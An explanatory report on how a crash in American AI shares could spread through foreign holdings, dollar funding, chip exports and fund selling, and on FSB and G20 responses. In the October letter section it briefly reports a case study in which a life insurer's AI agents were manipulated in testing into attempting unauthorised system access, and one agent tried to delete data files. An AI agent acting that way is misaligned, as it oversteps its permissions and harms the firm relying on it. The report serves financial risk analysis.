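Foreign investors held $19.9 trillion of US shares in June 2025, so people in many other countries would lose money if American AI shares fell. Bailey warned of such a correction, which in the FSB's words "could spread across borders". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), he thought the growing investment between AI companies and cloud providers could carry a shock from one country to another. A shock could also spread through dollar borrowing, orders for chips, and global funds that sell in one country to cover losses in another.

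### Who owns US shares abroad

Foreign holdings of US shares grew by $3 trillion in the year to June 2025, according to an annual survey by the US Treasury. The largest amounts were in the Cayman Islands ($2.16 trillion), Canada ($2.07 trillion) and the United Kingdom ($2.06 trillion). The recorded location may not be where a fund's managers or customers are. Many Cayman funds are hedge funds with American managers, and funds in Luxembourg and Ireland, which held another $2.8 trillion between them, have customers around the world.

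Norway held $826 billion, more than one and a half times its annual output, mostly through its government's oil fund. The fund has no lenders and can wait for prices to recover.

A 20% fall in US shares would cost foreign holders about $4 trillion. If they cut their yearly spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, as American households do, spending outside the United States would fall by about $127 billion. That is roughly 0.15% of output there, compared with 1.2% of output in the United States. Losses on US shares alone are therefore unlikely to cause a recession elsewhere, though share prices in other countries would probably fall as well.

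Anyone who owns a world index fund has a large stake in American companies, which made up about 70% of the MSCI World index in 2025. The IMF puts their share of the global stock market at nearly 55%. The index figure is higher partly because MSCI World leaves out emerging markets.

A European saver in such a fund also depends on the dollar's value in euros:

loss on the fund = share in US shares × [1 − (1 − fall in shares) × (1 − fall in dollar)]

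If a euro-based share fund has 70% of its money in US shares and they fall 20%, the fund loses 14%, assuming its other shares hold their value. If the dollar also falls 10% against the euro, the US shares lose 28% in euros and the fund loses 19.6%.

The fund can hedge by agreeing now to sell dollars later at a fixed rate. Suppose it has €100 million, including €70 million in US shares, and hedges all of that €70 million. The table shows what it loses if those shares fall 20%, excluding the cost of the hedge.

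| | Loss without a hedge | Loss with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar falls 10% | 19.6% | 12.6% |
| Dollar doesn't move | 14% | 14% |
| Dollar rises 10% | 8.4% | 15.4% |

Hedging protects the fund against a falling dollar but can leave it short of cash when the dollar rises. If the dollar rises 10%, the fund owes €7 million on its hedge. The rise also makes its US shares worth more in euros, but it can't spend that gain without selling some of them.

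The European Central Bank (ECB) calculated in its *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* that the dollar's fall in 2025 took about €150 billion off the value of US shares held by euro area funds, insurers and pension funds. Rising share prices offset this loss that year, but those gains reversed after war broke out in the Middle East.

Foreign investors have also been lending to AI companies. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to the Dow Jones report that Morningstar carried. Some of those bonds are in euros, and Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that the ECB saw them as directly exposing euro area investors. A German pension fund that buys them avoids currency risk but can still lose money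 if AI disappoints.

### Why dollar borrowing needs constant renewal

Banks and funds outside the United States own many dollar assets, and they often get the dollars through currency swaps. A German insurer, for example, might swap euros for the dollars it needs.

1. The insurer gives a bank €90 million and receives $100 million. They agree to reverse the exchange in three months, at a rate they fix now.
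2. It buys a ten-year American corporate bond with the dollars.
3. After three months it owes the bank $100 million, but the bond still has almost ten years to run. It takes out a new swap and uses those dollars to settle the old one.
4. If dollars have become scarce, the new swap costs more. An extra two percentage points a year would add $500,000 over three months.
5. If no bank will renew the swap, the insurer has to sell the bond or buy $100 million in the currency market.

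The insurer can get into trouble even if the bond is sound. If many institutions reach the last step together, they lower the price of American bonds and drive up the dollar, making dollars even harder for others to get.

The Committee on the Global Financial System (CGFS), a forum of central bankers, confirmed in its 2026 report *Foreign currency funding risk and cross-border liquidity* that the dollar dominates foreign-currency borrowing in most countries. Banks in the United Kingdom, the euro area, Hong Kong, Japan and Canada do most of this borrowing. In the banking systems with suitable data, much of the money came from deposits by companies and other nonfinancial customers, who seldom withdraw all at once. Money from funds and other banks is less dependable.

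A bank's overseas office that runs short of dollars normally turns to its head office. This works less well in a general panic, because the head office wants to keep its own reserves and regulators may restrict transfers. For three of the five currencies the CGFS studied, more than 20% of banks' exposures were in places where regulators had restricted such transfers before.

Central banks are the last resort for dollar funding. The Federal Reserve lends dollars to other central banks, which lend them to banks in their own countries. These loans peaked at more than $580 billion in late 2008 and at about $449 billion in May 2020. Almost 80% of the jurisdictions in the CGFS's survey had some facility for lending dollars, but some central banks may be unable to obtain enough dollars. Funds and insurers usually can't borrow directly from central banks, so they need banks to keep lending to them.

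The FSB considered studying currency swaps in 2026 because of the risk they carry. Bloomberg's *Top Global Finance Watchdog Mulls Probe on FX Derivatives Market* (2026) put the market for currency derivatives at $155 trillion after growth of almost 20%. That figure adds up the amounts named in the contracts, so it greatly overstates what anyone could lose. The insurer's swap counts as $100 million, but a 10% move in the dollar changes its value by only about $10 million.

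The study was under way by April, according to the FSB (2026), but it has to work with poor data. The CGFS found large gaps in what authorities know about banks' and funds' currency derivatives and about when their foreign-currency debts fall due. A regulator can know that a country's insurers own many dollar bonds without knowing how much of the funding for those bonds they must renew next month.

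British and European authorities had already asked banks to test whether they could withstand a dollar shock, according to Reuters' *IMF warns banks and supervisors of liquidity risks* (2025).

### Chips, memory and equipment

Lost orders could hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than losses on American shares. Electronic components, computers and communications equipment made up roughly three-quarters of Taiwan's exports in 2025. Semiconductors made up about 24% of South Korea's, and that share probably rose in 2026 as demand for memory chips grew. The 2025 figures include chips for phones and cars, which customs statistics don't separate from AI chips, so AI's share of each country's exports was smaller.

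Suppose an American cloud company cancels a $10 million server order from a Taiwanese manufacturer, which would have spent $6 million on foreign parts. Taiwan's exports fall by $10 million, but its output falls by only $4 million. Suppliers such as Korean memory makers and American chip designers lose the other $6 million. Export figures therefore overstate how much Taiwan would lose, and one cancelled order reduces output in several countries.

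Memory makers face an additional danger because their prices change quickly. If a Korean company sells 10% fewer chips and the price drops 30%, its revenue falls by 37%. Equipment makers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, can lose orders even if chip sales only stop growing, because a chipmaker with steady sales doesn't need another factory.

In 2001, after the dot-com crash, Taiwan's exports fell by about 17% and its economy shrank. South Korea's chip exports fell by about 45% that year, but its economy still grew because other industries and consumers kept spending. When Korean chip exports fell by about 24% in 2023, the economy again avoided a recession. The Korean results are only partly reassuring, because chips are a larger share of the country's exports now than in either year.

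The shock would spread more slowly through trade than through financial markets, because chipmakers would still have orders to fill. Exports might hold up for months after share prices fell, which would give governments time to prepare but could also make the early damage look smaller than it was.

### Selling in one country to cover losses in another

Global funds can spread losses to companies that have nothing to do with AI. If customers withdraw $10 billion from a world index fund with 70% of its money in the United States, the fund sells about $3 billion of shares in other countries. A fund whose manager picks its shares may sell even more abroad, because the manager would rather sell a Swiss food company's shares that have held their value than an American chipmaker's shares that have just fallen by half.

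American investors could spread trouble in the same way if the fall began in Asia. They held $15.3 trillion of foreign shares at the end of 2025, up from $12.1 trillion a year earlier, according to the US Treasury (2026).

Emerging-market funds are a less obvious link. Taiwan and South Korea made up about a third of MSCI's emerging-markets index at the end of 2025, mainly because of their chipmakers. Investors who bought these funds to avoid depending on American technology companies therefore still had a good deal of money in AI-related shares. If they sell after TSMC's share price falls, the funds also have to sell shares in Brazilian banks and Indian manufacturers.

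The outbreak of war in the Middle East showed how widespread such selling can be. The ECB found that insurers and pension funds joined investment funds in cutting their holdings of shares and riskier bonds, which they had not done in other recent sell-offs. This matters because insurers and pension funds can often keep their investments when others have to sell. Markets still worked normally despite the selling.

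Governments and companies in emerging economies could then pay more to borrow. If a government refinances $10 billion of dollar bonds at 10% instead of 7%, it pays another $300 million a year in interest. If its currency also falls 20% against the dollar, every dollar it owes costs 25% more in local money. Foreign investors withdrew about $83 billion from emerging markets' shares and bonds in March 2020, before most of those countries had many cases of Covid-19.

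The IMF found that uncertainty makes foreign-currency funding more expensive and exchange rates more volatile, particularly for emerging markets. Countries whose debts and income are in different currencies are at greater risk. Many large emerging economies now borrow mainly in their own currencies and hold substantial dollar reserves, so they should withstand a shock better than they did in the 1990s. But foreign owners of their local-currency bonds would still lose money if the currency fell, so they might sell.

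### The United Kingdom, the euro area and South Korea

South Korea is a useful comparison with the two European economies, although it is an unusual emerging market. MSCI classes it as emerging, while the IMF classes it as advanced. The table compares holdings of US shares, taken from the US Treasury's survey, with approximate output in 2025. The euro area figure covers only its six largest holders.

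| | US shares held, June 2025 | As a share of annual output | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $2.1 trillion | About half | Investment funds and dollar borrowing |
| Euro area | At least $4.6 trillion | About a quarter | Funds, insurers and pension funds |
| South Korea | $0.6 trillion | About a third | Chip exports and domestic shares |

British holdings are large relative to the country's output, but London manages money for investors worldwide, who would bear part of the loss. Dollar funding also matters so much to Britain because London is a large financial centre. In July the Bank of England reported that leverage in equity markets had increased substantially since December, which adds to the risk of forced sales of British government bonds like those of 2022.

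Euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI shares. The ECB judged in its *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* that a correction in AI assets would not hurt them much by itself but could hurt them through their strong links with nonbanks. The banks owe nonbanks more than nonbanks owe them. A fund that needs cash for a margin call may withdraw its deposits from a bank, which then has to replace that funding.

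The nonbanks themselves have become more exposed to a fall in US share prices. They held about €17 trillion of securities at the end of 2025, according to the ECB's *How Cross-Border Flows via Non-bank Financial Institutions Constrain Financing*. Since late 2023 their purchases had raised the proportion of their portfolios held in US shares by about 2.7 percentage points, and rising prices had raised it further. Those purchases stalled in the second half of 2025.

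Euro area banks are also well able to absorb losses. In 2025 their operating profits before loan losses were more than four times what they set aside for those losses, and their capital ratios reached a record high. The ECB's concern about nonbanks is therefore more persuasive as a warning about market losses than about bank failures.

South Korea would suffer more than the euro area or Britain if companies stopped building data centres. Samsung and SK hynix make up a large part of both its exports and its stock market, so export income and household savings would fall together. South Korea has also needed outside help to get dollars in past crises, with the Federal Reserve giving the Bank of Korea temporary swap lines of $30 billion in 2008 and $60 billion in 2020. The euro area and Britain have standing swap lines. South Korea's banks came through the July crash with little damage, however.

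India, Brazil, Turkey and South Africa were not among the 25 largest foreign holders of US securities in the Treasury's survey, so direct losses on American AI shares would probably do them less harm. The greater risk to them is that foreign investors would sell their bonds and currencies.

### Would the dollar rise or fall?

The dollar usually rises in a crisis because borrowers need it to repay debts and frightened investors want safe American bonds. It gained about a fifth against other major currencies between July and November 2008, and about 8% in less than two weeks in March 2020. The IMF found that people and institutions outside the United States typically increase their dollar purchases by 24 percentage points when uncertainty jumps.

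In April 2025, the dollar fell by between 4% and 5%, and US shares and government bonds fell too. Many foreign investors had not hedged their American holdings against a fall in the dollar because they expected it to rise when shares fell. When it didn't, some rushed to hedge by selling dollars, which pushed the currency down further.

A rising dollar would reduce losses for unhedged savers in Europe and Asia, as in the example of the index fund. But it would hurt countries and companies with dollar debts, and funds that had hedged would need cash for their currency contracts. Swaps would probably become more expensive to renew when more borrowers needed them. The Federal Reserve would have to lend dollars abroad, as it did in 2008 and 2020, to stop a dollar shortage from spreading.

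If the dollar fell, borrowers with dollar debts would get some relief, and cheaper imports would make it easier for central banks outside the United States to cut interest rates. But foreign owners of American shares would lose more, and exporters that earn dollars would also suffer, adding to the damage in South Korea and Taiwan.

Taiwan is especially vulnerable to a weak US dollar. It held $677 billion of long-term American debt in June 2025, much of it owned by life insurers that owe their customers Taiwan dollars. In May 2025 the Taiwan dollar rose by as much as 8% in two trading days as exporters and insurers hurried to sell US dollars. An AI crash that weakened the US dollar could therefore hit Taiwan's chipmakers and its insurers at the same time.

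Whether the dollar rose or fell would probably depend on what started the fall in markets and how much forced selling followed. A scramble for cash would push the dollar up. Funds that hedge their American shares against a weaker dollar would add to the rise, because once those shares lost value, the funds would have sold too many dollars in advance and would have to buy some back. The dollar could fall if investors instead lost confidence in US economic policy or decided to keep less of their money in American technology companies.

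The dollar could rise and then fall. After the dot-com crash began in March 2000, it kept rising until early 2002, then lost about a third of its value against other major currencies by the end of 2004. There was little sign in 2026 that foreigners were abandoning American assets. They bought a net $262.8 billion of long-term US securities in May, according to the US Treasury's *Press notice TIC for Jul 2026* (2026), and the ECB noted that month that US government bonds had served as a safe haven since the war began. The dollar is therefore more likely to rise at first in a sudden AI crash with heavy margin calls. A lasting loss of faith in American technology companies would make it more likely to fall later.

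## What Bailey urged, and what exists to limit the danger

Bailey warned the G20 about borrowing and high share prices, but his August requests to governments and firms concerned AI models and cyber risk. The FSB's press release, its summary and the detailed accounts of the letter contain no request about valuations or leverage. He may have seen no need for one, because the FSB had already published recommendations on nonbanks' leverage in July 2025. National authorities have carried out only some of those recommendations.

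### Requests to governments and firms

Bailey asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis", according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). He thought this should be a priority because many jurisdictions had no procedures for managing the most advanced models. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets this as a call for developers to test and secure their models before release, so that banks do not have to contain the risks afterwards.

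Finance ministers and central bank governors can do only part of this, since other ministries and parliaments usually write the laws for AI developers. National controls can also hinder a global approach. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, but withheld it from the public. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* notes that the US government at one point limited access to US nationals. That kept the model from some attackers, but also from foreign banks that could have used it to find their own flaws first. Bailey told the G20 that the FSB was studying how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence, Martin reported.

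Bailey wanted financial firms to find and fix software flaws faster, but warned that faster patching could itself cause disruption. FSB members had raised the same concern at their June meeting (FSB, 2026). If a bank installs 50 updates a month and each has a 1% chance of breaking something important, the bank has about a 40% chance of at least one breakdown that month. Testing might reduce the chance per update to 0.1% and the monthly risk to about 5%, but it gives attackers more time to use the flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

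He also urged firms to make sure they can restore their systems from "bare metal". This means starting with empty machines, reinstalling all the software and loading data from backups that attackers couldn't reach. Ordinary backups may not be enough, because an attacker who has been inside a bank's network for months may have damaged them too.

Bailey's third request was that firms make sure their shared technology suppliers could withstand an attack. He told them to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". The blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, distinguishes this from planning for one's own outage. A bank can keep a spare system, but it can't tell how many of its trading partners depend on the same supplier. The FSB had already planned to work with firms in 2026 on major operational disruptions, according to JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme*.

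Some authorities have gone beyond recommendations. The ECB told euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threat from new AI models. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies they would oversee directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Bailey's letter announced no new rule, stress test or data collection, as elmerdata points out, and the FSB said only that it was looking at what steps it could take.

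### How a cyberattack could start a market fall

Bailey wrote that AI-assisted attacks could undermine confidence across the financial system and, separately, that a large shock could trigger several vulnerabilities. The published passages do not describe how an attack would cause share prices to fall. One possible route begins with an attack on a software company that keeps collateral records for dozens of hedge funds and the banks that lend to them.

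1. Attackers use an AI model to find an unknown flaw in the company's software, then alter some of the records.
2. The company shuts its systems down. The banks no longer know for certain which fund has pledged what, or whether the attackers have also reached other firms.
3. The banks protect themselves by asking for more collateral and delaying payments.
4. Funds sell whatever they can still trade. Some of the usual buyers rely on the same software and stay out of the market.
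5. Prices fall, so leveraged ETFs and investors with margin loans have to sell as well.

The hedge fund in the earlier example held $20 billion of shares and had $1 billion more than its lenders required. If they raised their requirement on the shares from 30% to 40%, the fund would be $1 billion short even if prices hadn't moved. It would have to sell $2.5 billion of shares or find the cash elsewhere. Leverage increases the selling that follows an attack, though it doesn't make the attack more likely.

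A smaller version happened in November 2023, when ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, disabled systems at the US brokerage of the Chinese bank ICBC. The brokerage could not settle its Treasury trades normally and temporarily owed the bank BNY $9 billion, so its parent company had to put in more money. The Treasury market kept working, which is reassuring about an attack on a single firm but less so about an attack on a supplier that many firms share.

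Britain's National Risk Register, which Martin describes, includes a scenario much worse than a fall in share prices alone. In it, attackers overwrite data at the core of the financial system, and repairs could take years. People stop trusting their account balances and withdraw their money.

The hyperscalers connect the two halves of Bailey's letter most directly. Banks run many of their systems on these companies' clouds, and the companies make up much of the stock market's value. A successful attack on one of them could stop banks from making payments and lower AI share prices on the same day. If the attackers had used a frontier model, governments might also restrict new releases, and investors would wait longer for the profits they expect. At a required return of 8%, delaying all of a company's future profits by a year lowers its value by about 7%, so shareholders would lose much less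 from safer release than from a serious attack.

### What the leverage recommendations would change

When the FSB (2025) sent the G20 its recommendations on nonbank leverage, Bailey said they focus on leverage in core markets, such as government bonds, and on the connection between leveraged nonbanks and the big banks that finance them. Under the recommendations, each country should monitor these risks and choose measures that suit them.

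The recommendations therefore fit the concerns Bailey raised in April better than the one he added in August. They cover hedge funds that borrow from large banks to buy shares. They are less useful for leveraged ETFs, and they don't cover momentum funds that don't borrow.

Higher collateral requirements in calm times would reduce forced selling in a panic. The basis-trading fund in the earlier example had to sell half of its $100 million of Treasuries when the repo requirement doubled to 4% and the futures margin to 2%. If a rule had set the repo requirement at 4% from the start, the fund could have bought only $60 million of Treasuries. In the panic, only the futures margin would have risen, and the fund would have sold $10 million instead of $50 million. This works only if lenders don't raise the repo requirement above 4% in the panic.

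A direct limit on leverage also keeps positions smaller, but in a sell-off it forces funds already at the limit to sell. A buffer that funds may use up in bad times avoids this. After the British pension crisis of 2022, regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg required funds that hold British government bonds for pension schemes to be able to withstand a three-percentage-point rise in yields. Those funds can now absorb a large loss before they have to sell.

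Banks can limit their clients' leverage themselves if they know how much those clients have borrowed elsewhere. Archegos, an American firm that managed one family's money, built up huge bets on a few shares through swaps with several banks, none of which could see the whole position. When the shares fell in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. The FSB wants leveraged investors to give their lenders more information. This is probably its most useful recommendation for AI shares, because a bank that sees only part of a concentrated bet will think it much safer than it is.

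Central clearing puts a clearing house between the buyer and the seller. The clearing house collects margin from both sides and cancels out offsetting trades. If a dealer has agreed to buy $10 billion of Treasuries from one firm and sell $9 billion of the same bonds to another, it is left with a net purchase of $1 billion. These smaller net positions give dealers more room to buy when other investors are selling.

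Better data could help regulators see a forced sale coming, though it can't stop one. The FSB set up a task force on nonbank data in 2025 and chose leveraged trading in government bonds as its test case. If regulators knew that five funds held most of a trade, they could press those funds' banks to ask for more collateral before a crisis. During a crisis, a central bank could tell more quickly whether it needed to lend to funds or dealers, or buy bonds.

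Stress tests of nonbanks are meant to show how firms would react to one another. In a test that ended in November 2024, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses what they would do in a sudden market shock. Some funds were counting on repo loans that the banks said they would not make. Testing one firm at a time would not have revealed this mismatch, because each firm's plan looked reasonable by itself.

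A national authority has to adopt each of these measures before it has any effect. Progress has been uneven.

| Measure | Who has to act | Examples of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum collateral for repo loans | Central banks and market regulators | The Bank of England published a discussion paper in September 2025 |
| Central clearing of Treasuries | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC adopted a rule in 2023, then postponed its main deadlines in 2025 to the end of 2026 and mid-2027 |
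| Limits and buffers for funds | Fund regulators | Ireland and Luxembourg introduced their buffers in 2024 |
| Stricter checks by banks on leveraged clients | Bank supervisors | Global standard-setters published guidelines in December 2024 |
| Data on hedge funds | Market regulators, and lawmakers where the law blocks sharing | US regulators adopted fuller reporting in 2024 and had postponed it three times by September 2025 |
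| Stress tests of nonbanks | Central banks, with firms' cooperation | The Bank of England began a second test, on private credit and private equity, in December 2025 and planned to report in early 2027 |

Most of this progress concerns government bonds and banks. South Korea's curbs on leveraged funds, which it adopted in response to its own losses, did more to limit borrowing to buy AI shares than anything in the table.

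### What the G20 did at Asheville

The finance ministers and central bank governors did not respond directly to Bailey's warning about markets. The G20 chair's statement after the meeting (G20, 2026) contains nothing on share valuations or investors' borrowing. Its phrase "potential risks of disorderly adjustment" appears in a passage about trade imbalances between countries.

The ministers welcomed investment in AI for its potential to raise productivity and acknowledged possible risks to the financial sector. They also wanted to use AI to strengthen cyber defences. They endorsed AI's "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" but did not take up Bailey's request for safe release worldwide.

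They supported the FSB's work and promised to address vulnerabilities in the financial sector, modernise regulation and simplify rules that were "overly burdensome". China objected to four paragraphs, but these dealt with the world economy and energy, trade imbalances and the restructuring of poor countries' debts. Every member present therefore accepted the passages on financial regulation and AI.

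The United States held the G20 presidency and put economic growth at the centre of the agenda. Its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that countries should deal with public debt by growing faster than they borrow. US debt is close to 100% of GDP and the deficit is about 6%, so output in dollars would have to grow by about 6.4% a year just to stop debt from rising as a share of GDP. If inflation were 3.5%, real growth would have to be nearly 3%, compared with an average of a little over 2% in the past two decades.

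Successful AI could provide some of the missing growth, so Bessent's approach partly depends on the outcome that investors in AI shares are counting on. If AI disappoints, share prices and tax revenue will fall together, and the government will have to borrow more just as investors are losing money. Growth also lowers the debt ratio too slowly to help in a sudden panic. Even if the ratio started to fall, hedge funds would still hold Treasuries with borrowed money, and the government would still have to refinance its short-term bills.

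### The October letter and its reports

Bailey's next letter, on 12 October, introduced a set of reports that the US presidency had requested. The FSB published most of them that week, according to its list of releases (FSB, 2026). As in August, its announcement did not call for new measures on equity leverage.

The report on AI adoption sets out 12 voluntary practices for financial firms. Four deal with how a firm governs its use of AI, and eight with choosing, testing and supervising particular systems, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices include protecting against cyberattacks and planning for the failure of an outside AI supplier. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

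These practices would help a firm that followed them, but they cover only part of the cyber risk Bailey described, because a bank that supervises its own AI agents well can still be attacked by someone else's. The practices also do not affect whether AI shares are too expensive.

The FSB's consultation on regulatory modernisation, published on 14 October, proposed principles for making rules and supervision more efficient and more focused on risk, as Basar reported. Their effect on leverage will depend on how countries apply them. A regulator could use them to drop duplicate reports and collect better data on hedge funds, or just to reduce the amount of data it collects.

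The third report reviewed public backstop funding, which is temporary government or central bank lending to a failed bank while the authorities restructure it. The FSB's *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026) set out to examine how countries keep such lending temporary and protect taxpayers. The final report found gaps in countries' arrangements. Switzerland had such a gap in March 2023, when its government had to use an emergency decree to guarantee central bank loans of up to 100 billion francs as Credit Suisse was collapsing.

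A backstop could stop one bank's failure from spreading, and it works better if people know about it in advance. But it would be used only after a market fall had brought down a large bank, and it would not help a hedge fund facing a margin call.

### Could limits on leverage do harm?

Borrowed money pays for many of the trades that keep markets working, so limits on leverage could leave fewer buyers. If regulators raised the total requirement on the basis trade from 3% to 5% and hedge funds added no money, the $830 billion trade would shrink to about $500 billion. Other investors would have to buy about $330 billion of Treasuries, roughly 1% of US government debt held by the public, and they might want a higher yield.

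However, the funds would probably add some money. In the earlier example, a 5% requirement would cut the fund's three-month return from 2.3% to 1.8%, well above the 1% available from lending cash in the repo market. At full size, the trade would need only about $17 billion more of the funds' own money. Buyers who disappear in a panic are also less useful to the government than they appear in calm times. A small, permanent rise in yields could be worth accepting to avoid another March 2020, if regulators raise the requirements gradually and not during a sell-off.

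A harder problem is that funds can move their borrowing. A fund that faces strict repo rules in one country can borrow in another, or use swaps to get the same exposure. The FSB therefore recommends cross-border cooperation and similar treatment for trades that carry similar risks. South Korea extended its curbs to leveraged funds listed abroad, but a regulator has much less control over a hedge fund that can choose where to borrow.

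Central clearing reduces the danger that one trader's failure will bring down others, but it makes the whole market depend on the clearing house. An attack that disabled the clearing house would stop far more trading than an attack on any single dealer. Regulators who require more clearing therefore need to hold clearing houses to the recovery standards that Bailey wants for other shared suppliers.

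### Can voluntary standards survive deregulation?

The FSB has no power to make its members adopt any of this, but shared standards can work when governments want them to. The Basel III rules for banks aren't legally binding either, yet most large economies wrote the bulk of them into law, and banks now have much more capital than they did in 2008.

But Basel III followed a crisis that had cost taxpayers dearly, and no recent loss outside the banking system has created comparable pressure for reform. In October 2025 Bailey reported concerns that "the impetus to implement reforms may be weakening". The FSB was then reviewing how it checks whether countries carry out the reforms they have agreed. Better checks would show more clearly which countries were falling behind, but a government that had decided against a reform could ignore the findings.

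Lighter rules also have political support. *G20 financial watchdog backs modernising regulations* (Jones, 2025) reports that the FSB made modernising regulation one of its priorities for 2026 as a US government keen to ease regulation prepared to lead the G20. Bailey supported the work while promising to watch vulnerabilities closely.

Lighter rules can reduce some risks while adding to others. In November 2025 US regulators relaxed a requirement that made the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, including safe ones such as Treasuries. Dealers now have more room to buy government bonds in a panic, and a lack of room was one of the main problems in March 2020. But they can also use that room to lend more to hedge funds, which would add to the forced selling that dealers might later have to absorb. Stricter collateral and clearing rules would reduce that danger, but regulators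 eased the capital requirement more than a year before the deadlines for clearing Treasuries.
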